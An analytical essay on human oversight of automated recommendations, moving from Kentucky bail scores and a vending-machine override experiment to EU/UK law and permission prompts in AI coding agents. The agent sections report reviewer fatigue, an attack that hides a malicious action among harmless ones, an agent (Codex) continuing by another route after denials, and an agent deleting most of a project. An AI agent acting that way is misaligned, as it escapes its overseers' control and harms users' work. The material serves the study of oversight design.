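Judges overrode the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered, but it still raised the rate of release without money bail by about half. The override rate doesn't measure this effect, because it counts the cases in which the judge disagreed, not those in which the recommendation changed the judge's mind. If judges would have released 31 of 100 defendants without money bail anyway and now release 46, the recommendation has changed 15 decisions, even though judges still override it in 54 cases.

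Some of the increase might have come from the risk level, which a few judges may not have heard before the law made it compulsory. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level, Albright compared defendants just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points has almost the same predicted risk as someone with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, scoring 13 rather than 14 raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the difference was already 6.5 points. Part of it came from the risk label, and part may have come from defendants' records, since about 60 per cent of those just above the line had an earlier conviction for a felony (a serious crime), compared with about 40 per cent of those just below it. The labels and records still differed after the law, so subtracting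 6.5 from 12.7 removes their effect and leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

This estimate is still slightly too high if some judges had not been hearing the labels before the law. The recommendation is the same for low and moderate risk, so a difference in release at the line between them reflects the label alone. Being labelled low instead of moderate raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they must have heard it in about 80 per cent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). The other 20 per cent can account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points to a base of 16 per cent, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

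The weakness of this calculation is that the data from before the law cover less than three months, so the earlier figures are imprecise. Cases with a minor charge and no risk factors are a useful check, because a judge hardly needs a formula to see that these defendants are low-risk. Even in these cases, releases without money bail rose by about 15 points.

### Blame as a cost of overriding

Albright suggests that a recommendation can affect a well-informed judge's decision, even if it contains no new information, by changing how much blame the judge would bear for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature, but one who set more lenient bail than recommended has nobody else to blame.

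In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge compares two expected losses. The expected loss from release without money bail is *p*·*b*, where *p* is the chance that the defendant misses court or commits a crime and *b* is the blame that would follow. The expected loss from money bail is *d*·*c*, where *d* is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and *c* is how much the judge minds that. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *b* is 3, *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. The expected loss is then 0.6 for release and 0.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces *b* from 3 to 2, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses release, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant has not changed.

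Even without a recommendation, judges are blamed more for leniency than for strictness. The public can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well outside, so a judge who is too strict is rarely found out. A recommendation to release works against this imbalance, while a recommendation to detain would strengthen it. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics complained in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

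The bail data are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. They count against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges. Judges may have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or some may have followed the recommendation because it was easier than thinking of a reason to depart from it. The law introduced the recommendation and the duty to give a reason at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Doctors' acceptance of preset quantities suggests that even a very small effort can discourage people from choosing something else, although a judge has more reason than a doctor to fear criticism in the press.

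Albright cites other evidence that recommendations influence decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended by guidelines, and found that the mistakes affected the sentences judges gave. The judges were experienced professionals who were free to depart from the guidelines, so these were errors of commission. Hausman found that US immigration authorities released about half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, however, so part of that fall may have had another cause.

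### How the effect faded

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases over several years. The state's risk assessment law clearly changed how judges set bail, but it led to only a small increase in the number of people released, presumably because many defendants who no longer had to post money would have managed to pay it. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

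By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy said that judges often disregarded the tool.

Blame alone does not easily explain the fading, because the legislature's recommendation was still there in 2016 and judges could still have used it as protection from blame. Judges may have found that it protected them less than they expected once some released defendants had committed crimes. Or giving a reason may have taken some thought in 2011 and become routine by 2016, much as doctors learn to pick "Will monitor" from a list. Albright's data end in 2013, when Kentucky stopped using the same version of the score, and cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

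A legislature that wanted a lasting effect could have made overriding harder, for instance by requiring judges to write a reason that somebody else would read. That would have protected more defendants from money bail they could not afford, but it would also have discouraged judges from acting on facts the checklist left out, such as a threat against a witness.

### Differences by race

In an earlier version of the same paper, Albright (2024) found that making the same recommendation for everyone with the same score widened racial gaps, though it might be expected to narrow them. Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores.

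One explanation is that individual judges applied it unequally. The Intercept describes 2019 research in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took moderate risk to mean low risk for white defendants and "a signal of higher risk" for Black ones.

The 2024 analysis attributes most of the gap to differences between judges instead. Judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This can produce a large gap even if every judge treats the two groups alike. In a hypothetical example, one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judge follows the recommendation 60 per cent of the time. Another county has 500 of each, and its judge follows the recommendation 40 per cent of the time. Across both counties, about 53 per cent of white defendants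 and 43 per cent of Black defendants get the recommended bail.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Reviewers would find no bias in either judge's overrides in the imaginary counties, because neither judge discriminates between defendants in the same court. Persuading the second judge to follow the recommendation as often as the first would close the gap there, but it would do little to correct a judge who interprets the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

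Stevenson's results also suggest that geography played a role. After allowing for different trends in different regions, she found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in who stayed in jail. This is consistent with the 2024 finding, which concerns the kind of bail judges set, because a defendant given money bail can still get out by paying it.

### Rationing overrides in a vending-machine company

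Kentucky let judges override recommendations as often as they liked, provided they gave a brief reason. A large Chinese vending-machine retailer instead tested a strict limit on overrides. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 553 of its workers. The company manages more than 59,000 machines and about 4,000 products, and software calculates how much of each product to put in a machine.

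A worker may have information that the software lacks, such as that an office next to the machine is about to close for a week, or may just have a hunch that nobody will buy the peach tea. The researchers assigned workers to one of three rules. Some could not override the software, some could override it freely, and some could reduce the recommended quantity for at most two products per machine.

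| Rule | Effect on stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

Holding less stock ties up less money and leaves fewer goods to expire, but the free overrides probably cost more than they saved. Suppose a machine sells goods worth 10,000 yuan a month at a 30 per cent margin and holds stock worth 5,000 yuan. Free overrides would reduce the stock by about 98 yuan but lose about 36 yuan in margin each month. They would be worthwhile only if holding that extra 98 yuan of stock for a month cost more than 36 yuan, which is unlikely unless the goods spoil very quickly. With the limit, overrides would reduce the stock by about 64 yuan without reducing sales.

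Limited overrides reduced stock by about two-thirds as much as free overrides did. If workers with a limit had made the same kinds of overrides, only fewer of them, sales should also have fallen by about two-thirds as much, or 0.8 per cent. Sales did not fall that much, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that workers with a limit chose better products to override.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A worker wants to reduce the quantities of ten products, two because of knowledge and eight on a hunch. Each of the first two changes saves 10 yuan and each of the other eight loses 3 yuan, so making all ten loses 4 yuan. If the worker may make only two changes and picks the two with the best reasons, the gain is 20 yuan. If the worker cannot tell knowledge from a hunch and picks two at random, the average loss is 0.8 yuan, so the limit reduces the loss but does not produce a gain.

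The allowance should therefore work best for people who know which of their own opinions are reliable. The experiment fits this, since the gains were largest among experienced workers. They were also larger for products on which workers had strong incentives and for products whose sales were still growing. Software trained on past sales could easily underestimate demand for a growing product, but workers' instinct to reduce the order seems unlikely to correct that.

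Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy that tailored the rule to each worker, and estimated that it would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent. This estimate is less certain than the others because nobody tried the policy on real machines. Workers who discovered that a colleague had a larger allowance might also resent it and take less care.

### Why an allowance is risky when errors are dangerous

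The vending experiment measured ordinary commercial decisions, in which a mistake leaves an empty slot or unsold crisps. It does not show that the number of overrides should be limited where a rare error can be disastrous.

An average over many small decisions can hide one very large loss. Suppose an allowance earns a company 2 yuan on each visit to a machine, but once in 100,000 visits it prevents a worker from correcting a failure that costs 1 million yuan. The failures cost an average of 10 yuan per visit, five times the gain. A trial of 20,000 visits would have an 82 per cent chance of containing no such failure, in which case its results would favour the allowance.

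Software errors also tend to come in clusters. If a faulty sensor registers a full machine as empty, every recommended quantity will be wrong, and a worker with two overrides can correct only two of them. A fixed allowance suits a system whose errors are independent, but it is too small when many occur together. A company could reduce this danger by letting workers stop the restocking or call a supervisor without using an override.

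A quota on judges' overrides would be unfair as well as risky, because a defendant with a strong case for different treatment could be held to the recommendation just because the judge had already used two overrides that morning. Similarly, the nearly hard stop in the hospital trial prevented many poor orders but also delayed a few that patients needed. These problems don't justify removing all limits on overrides, but they are reasons to examine the cases where blocking an override does the most harm, as well as the average effect.

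### When a credit score counts as the decision

Staff who have full authority to override a recommendation may still almost never do so. Whether a person or a computer made the decision then matters under European data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

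The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-reference agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to explain what information it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

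The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this division of labour on 7 December 2023 in Case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores.

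The Court was concerned about a gap in protection that could leave applicants without an explanation of their scores. If only the lender's final refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Despite the prohibition in Article 22, an organisation may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the case of a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The Court left the German court to decide whether a provision of German law on credit scoring met the conditions for an exception.

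Under the judgment, what staff do with a score matters more than what they are authorised to do, so an override button that a clerk never uses does not take the score outside Article 22. But the Court set no percentage at which a lender begins to draw strongly on a score, and the Kentucky figures show why one would be hard to choose. Judges there departed from most recommendations, so they might appear not to rely on them, yet the recommendation changed about 15 decisions in every 100. A lender might refuse 95 per cent of applicants with poor scores but would have refused 90 per cent of them without seeing the score, because their incomes were too low. The score's influence has to be measured by comparing these two rates, since the 95 per cent figure measures only how often the lender's decision agreed with the score.

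A lender could also try to escape the rule by overriding more often, even when its staff had no good reason to. That would lead to worse lending decisions, even though the figures would look better. A more useful test would be whether staff have information beyond the score, have time to read it, and sometimes change the result because of it.

### What the EU and UK require of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

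A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which makes it a consent design. Some exceptions apply to police and border authorities.

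These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

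Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer must have or how much effort an override may take. A bank could require three forms and a manager's signature for every override and still claim that its staff could override. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. A fixed allowance like the vending company's would be harder to defend, since after two overrides the worker could no longer disregard the output.

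The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR so that a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

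The Act also relaxed the restriction, so organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health. The UK test of whether a decision is solely automated therefore mostly determines whether these safeguards apply, whereas under the EU rule a solely automated decision can be unlawful unless an exception applies.

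### Whether people can do what the law asks

All of these rules assume that a suitably placed person will improve on the computer's output. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Policies for "meaningful" oversight usually ask that people be free to override the algorithm, but both members of the public and public servants tend to do so in ways that make decisions worse. These policies also ask that people understand the algorithm, but explanations and transparency have not improved oversight. Finally, they ask people to weigh all the relevant information, but an algorithm draws people's attention towards the factors it emphasises, often without their noticing.

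Green also worries that a person's presence makes a poor algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the last word, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Hawley says much the same happened to the Patriot crews. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on either.

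The Kentucky and vending-machine results partly support Green. Letting stock workers override recommendations freely reduced sales, and judges with discretion treated defendants with the same score differently. But a judge's override cannot simply be counted as an error, because the legislature and the judge disagreed partly about how much risk to accept, and accuracy figures cannot settle that.

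In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and concludes that institutions should be designed with these weaknesses in mind. He distinguishes oversight in which a decision cannot be made without a human from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. This is close to the distinction between consent and veto, and he argues that the two kinds of oversight need different remedies.

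The vending experiment modestly supports this reply. The same kind of worker, with the same software and no extra training, did harm under one override rule but not under another. Green's evidence that people generally override badly therefore does not establish that they must do so under every rule. It does put the burden of proof on the organisation that claims its overseers are useful. The retailer met that burden by comparing the results of different override rules before choosing one, which few banks or courts have tried.

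## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Like the vending-machine retailer, a maker of AI coding agents has tested how well people supervise its software. A coding agent is a program that uses an AI language model to do programming work on the user's computer. Given a task, such as fixing a fault in a website, it reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again until it has finished. It does much of this by running commands, which are short typed instructions to the computer. A command can do almost anything the user can, including deleting every file on the machine, so many agents ask permission before running one.

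### From a proposed command to an approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares how six well-known agents handle commands. The language model writes a command and passes it to a program called the harness. In most of the agents, the harness compares the command with a list of rules and then runs it, refuses it, or shows the user a prompt and waits. After running a command, the harness gives the result to the model, which proposes the next step. One session can take hundreds of steps.

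A permission prompt is a consent design with no time limit. If the user is away, the command does not run, but the task also stalls. Prompts often offer options besides yes and no.

| Answer | This command | Similar commands later |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Runs | The agent asks again |
| Allow for this session | Runs | Run without a prompt until the session ends |
| Always allow | Runs | Run without a prompt in later sessions too |
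| Deny | Does not run | The agent asks again, and may try another way to do the same thing |

When a user chooses "always allow", the agent stops asking for consent to run any command that matches the new rule. For example, an agent asks to run a Python test, and the user chooses to always allow commands that start with "python". The agent later writes a Python script to delete some old files but gets the folder wrong. The script runs without a prompt because the rule covers any Python script, whatever it does.

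Zhong and colleagues give a real example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex showed the user a dense script for approval, which checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could approve the script and also stop Codex from asking again about "sed -i", the part that edits the file. Choosing that option would also have let Codex make the same kind of edit to other files without asking.

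Such rules are attractive because they reduce the number of prompts. In a hypothetical session of 100 commands, 60 run Python scripts. If the user chooses "always allow" at the first of these, the other 59 run without a prompt. The user has more time to read the prompts for the other 40 commands, but can no longer stop a harmful Python script before it runs.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

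Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. But the same users reject 39 per cent of plans, in which the agent outlines its work for approval.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad, a user who reads everything and rejects exactly those 30 approves 97 per cent. So does a user who rejects 30 at random, but that user stops only about one of the bad requests. The rate means little until somebody judges the individual decisions, as is also true of the rate at which doctors override medication alerts.

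The 39 per cent figure for plans shows that users read some of what the agent shows them, but it doesn't show that they should reject more commands either. A user may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, or because they would like to change one step. A command that runs the tests leaves much less to disagree with.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five per cent of users had a rule that allows any command, and another 43 per cent had one that allows any script in a language such as Python, which amounts to much the same thing. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with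 rules, so the total could be 48 per cent of active users or about 24 per cent. At some point, 62 per cent of users had turned prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

These rules make the 97 per cent approval rate a little more worrying. They mostly remove routine prompts, so a larger share of the remaining ones should deserve a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier company figure of 93 per cent. If the two figures measure the same thing, the approval rate rose while users were getting rid of routine prompts. If users had been reading the prompts carefully, the rate would probably have fallen, unless the agent had also become better at proposing sensible commands.

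### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

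Anthropic recorded each tester's answer and gave the same commands to an automated check that it was considering as a replacement for the prompts. It published the totals and the numbers of disagreements, and the other entries below are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
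| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89 per cent. The testers would have added little as a second safeguard. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers also did worse later in sessions, rejecting about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Even random timing would leave this problem if fast testers saw more prompts in the same time.

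Fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, even if it caused the whole decline in the catch rate. Testers who had seen few prompts already approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so a shorter session might raise the catch rate only from 5 to 17 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that the testers were not working on their own projects. Somebody who assumes that a test environment contains nothing valuable has little reason to worry about a deleted folder, whereas a programmer at work could lose a week's code. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The first effect seems likely to be larger, so 13.6 per cent is probably too low for programmers working on something they care about, though nobody can say by how much.

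Each tester saw only one dangerous command. This is more realistic than the Boeing 757 experiment, where pilots could learn to expect a conflict. But it gave the testers no chance to learn from a mistake, whereas a programmer who has lost files to an agent may read the next prompt more closely.

The comparison with the check also leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers or the check rejected harmless commands in this study. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is better designed in this respect because it examines decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests. Each of its 80 volunteers makes 12 decisions using one of four versions of the approval screen.

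The company that ran the study sells the product that did well in it. The gap between 143 and 937 is too large for small choices in the analysis to explain, but the choice of dangerous commands could affect both figures a great deal, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the study with different commands.

Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, and people doing risky work may have kept manual approval because of the risk. The percentages also depend on how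 many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each group.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that the automated check, called auto mode, would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In an update on 22 October, it said the same default would apply to most Claude apps on these plans from the following week. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, and Anthropic recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems. This recommendation makes sense only if people examine a few important commands much better than the testers examined theirs.

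### What programmers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and other software workers about how they deal with permission requests, and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and some chose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
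| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The survey respondents sound much more careful than the testers. Three-quarters of them say they look harder at risky requests, and a group that did so should catch a clearly dangerous command more often than the testers, who caught it 13.6 per cent of the time. Programmers may take more care on their own projects, or they may overestimate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. The respondents also volunteered for the survey, so they are probably more interested in permission requests than most users are.

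The interviews show more clearly how attention declines. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry to deliver something. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. A tool that stops prompting after ten approvals in a row might be turning a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

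An agent can also interpret a refusal more narrowly than the user intended. The user may have meant to rule out a goal, but denying a command blocks only one way of reaching it. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex was still respecting the limits.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar decline in attention among people who review code written by AI agents. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 per cent came to approve more and 35 per cent less. Justified trust in better code could explain higher approval, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that habit also contributed. Reviewing finished code differs from answering permission prompts because the agent does not have to stop and wait for approval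 of each command.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness.

How users reviewed actions, or their failure to review them, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. The language model's mistakes contributed to more reports (168), as did failures of the harness (218). Many reports had more than one cause.

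A user of the agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files. Cursor later deleted 90 per cent of the project. With the protection on, the user would have had to approve the deletions, which was the work they had wanted to avoid.

A permission prompt can look ordinary without showing what the command will do. A command such as "python3 setup.py" normally installs software, but the user who approves it approves whatever setup.py contains. The user would have to read the file to make an informed decision. The pilots whose flight computers deleted their altitude limits had the same problem.

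Public reports show how agents cause damage, but not how often. People who reject a bad command have no damage to report, so the collection cannot show how many accidents are prevented by prompts. The figures of 80 and 31 also don't show that turning prompts off is more dangerous than showing bad ones, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind there were.

### Why more prompts can catch fewer errors

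*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so asking about harmless commands leaves less for the dangerous ones.

In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20 per cent. The chance at request number *n* is max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, *n* − *C*)). A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to request 25, but has a 60 per cent chance of catching one at request 45 and a 20 per cent chance from request 65 onwards.

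In a hypothetical working day, an agent proposes 200 commands, four of them dangerous and evenly spread. If it asks for approval of all 200, the reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches an average of 1.5 of the four. A filter could instead send the reviewer only the 40 most suspicious commands and let the rest run. If three of the four dangerous commands are among the 40, the reviewer catches an average of 2.8, more than without the filter, even though the fourth runs unreviewed.

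This depends on the quality of the filter. In the example, asking about every command is better unless the filter picks out at least about 40 per cent of the dangerous ones.

Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, using risk scores from a language model to decide which to send to the reviewer. For each level of reviewer capacity, the least danger got through when actions were sent for review at an intermediate rate.

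| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions if the system asked for approval of 88 per cent of them. If it asked for approval of 26 per cent, the reviewer was still fresh and the attack failed.

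These results come from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result that too many requests do harm follows from that assumption. Two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous because Turan deliberately chose hard cases, while in ordinary work nearly all commands are harmless.

The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters most. The testers caught only 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions. If the reviewer in the invented working day catches 17 per cent for the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, asking about all 200 commands catches, on average, about 0.3 of the four dangerous ones. Asking about only 40 of them catches about 0.5. Fewer prompts still work better, but the reviewer misses most of the dangerous commands either way.

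### An experiment with fewer prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested different kinds of approval on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering messages and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

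Some participants approved or denied each action. Others saw only the ten actions that a model picked for review, including all seven unnecessary ones. The rest first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unnecessary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
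| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Prompts chosen by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participants' own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions here. This result does not contradict Turan, since 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, but it shows that cutting prompts has no benefit of its own when fatigue isn't the problem.

The poor result for people's own rules is more surprising. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked about an unnecessary action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for participants who were asked about every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

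Yan added extra participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group did reliably worse than people who approved everything, but not reliably worse than people who saw the model's selection. Some participants may also have welcomed an unnecessary action. All 31 people in the rules group who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it.

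Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unnecessary ones, compared with 13.6 per cent for the testers, even though the participants had no software training. One likely reason is that Yan described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money, so participants did not have to work out from code that the assistant was about to read private messages. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that making prompts clearer might help more than reducing their number.

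### Giving the user something to check

At certain prompts in Claude Code, the user can press a key to see an explanation of the command and its risks before anything runs, according to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The handbook recommends asking which files or accounts the command affects, whether it names them exactly, whether the user can undo it, whether it could reveal a password, and whether a read-only command would be enough.

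These are good questions, but answering them takes time. At 30 seconds per prompt, a programmer who gets 200 prompts a day would spend an hour and 40 minutes on them. Programmers can realistically read prompts closely only if something else handles the routine commands.

ConLeash, the system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), lets users set narrower permission rules by stating a limit in ordinary language, which it then enforces on the agent. For instance, a user could allow changes to one folder instead of allowing every Python script to run.

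Another approach is to have the user approve results instead of commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews one list of new, altered and deleted files at the end, and the agent can undo its own mistakes along the way. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. The agent must still ask before reading secrets, since nobody can undo a password leak. Users could also come to approve the final list out of habit if it is long and usually correct.

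In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want systems to make people think before they approve. At an important moment, the agent might ask what assumption the approval rests on, or what evidence would change the user's mind. Users could also record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not influence them. A programmer who has to write down the assumption "this deletes only the test database" may notice that the command names a different database.

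The proposal draws on research into other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test it on coding agents. It may not work well there, because Kentucky's judges and many hospital doctors could meet a similar requirement with a few routine words. A programmer who has to explain 200 approvals a day would probably soon be typing "looks fine". Asking for a reason might work better for the few commands that could do lasting damage, which is where Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking such questions. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on automation.

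They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, much as the vendor did with the testers. A reviewer who misses one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. Employees might reasonably see this as surveillance, particularly if the results end up in their performance reviews. But an employer could use the same method to compare programmers who have to give reasons with those who don't, by counting how many planted commands each group stops while working on their own projects.

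## AI agents that continue when nobody answers

A permission prompt in a coding agent waits until the user answers it. But some agents put a time limit on other requests, such as a request to approve a plan or answer a question, and continue when the time runs out. People often start an agent and then do something else, so the user may be away from the screen when the request appears.

### Plans that go ahead on a timer

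Google's coding agent Jules copies the user's project to a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and writes a plan before it changes any code. The user can open each step, ask for changes and click to approve the plan. If the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan itself, so there is "no need to babysit", according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google does not say how long Jules waits.

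This is a veto design for people who have probably stopped watching. The proposed UN rules for cars, by contrast, let a car start a lane change by itself only if the driver has recently looked in the relevant direction. The difference is probably justified, because a bad lane change can kill somebody, while a bad plan in Jules mostly produces unwanted code on a copy of the project.

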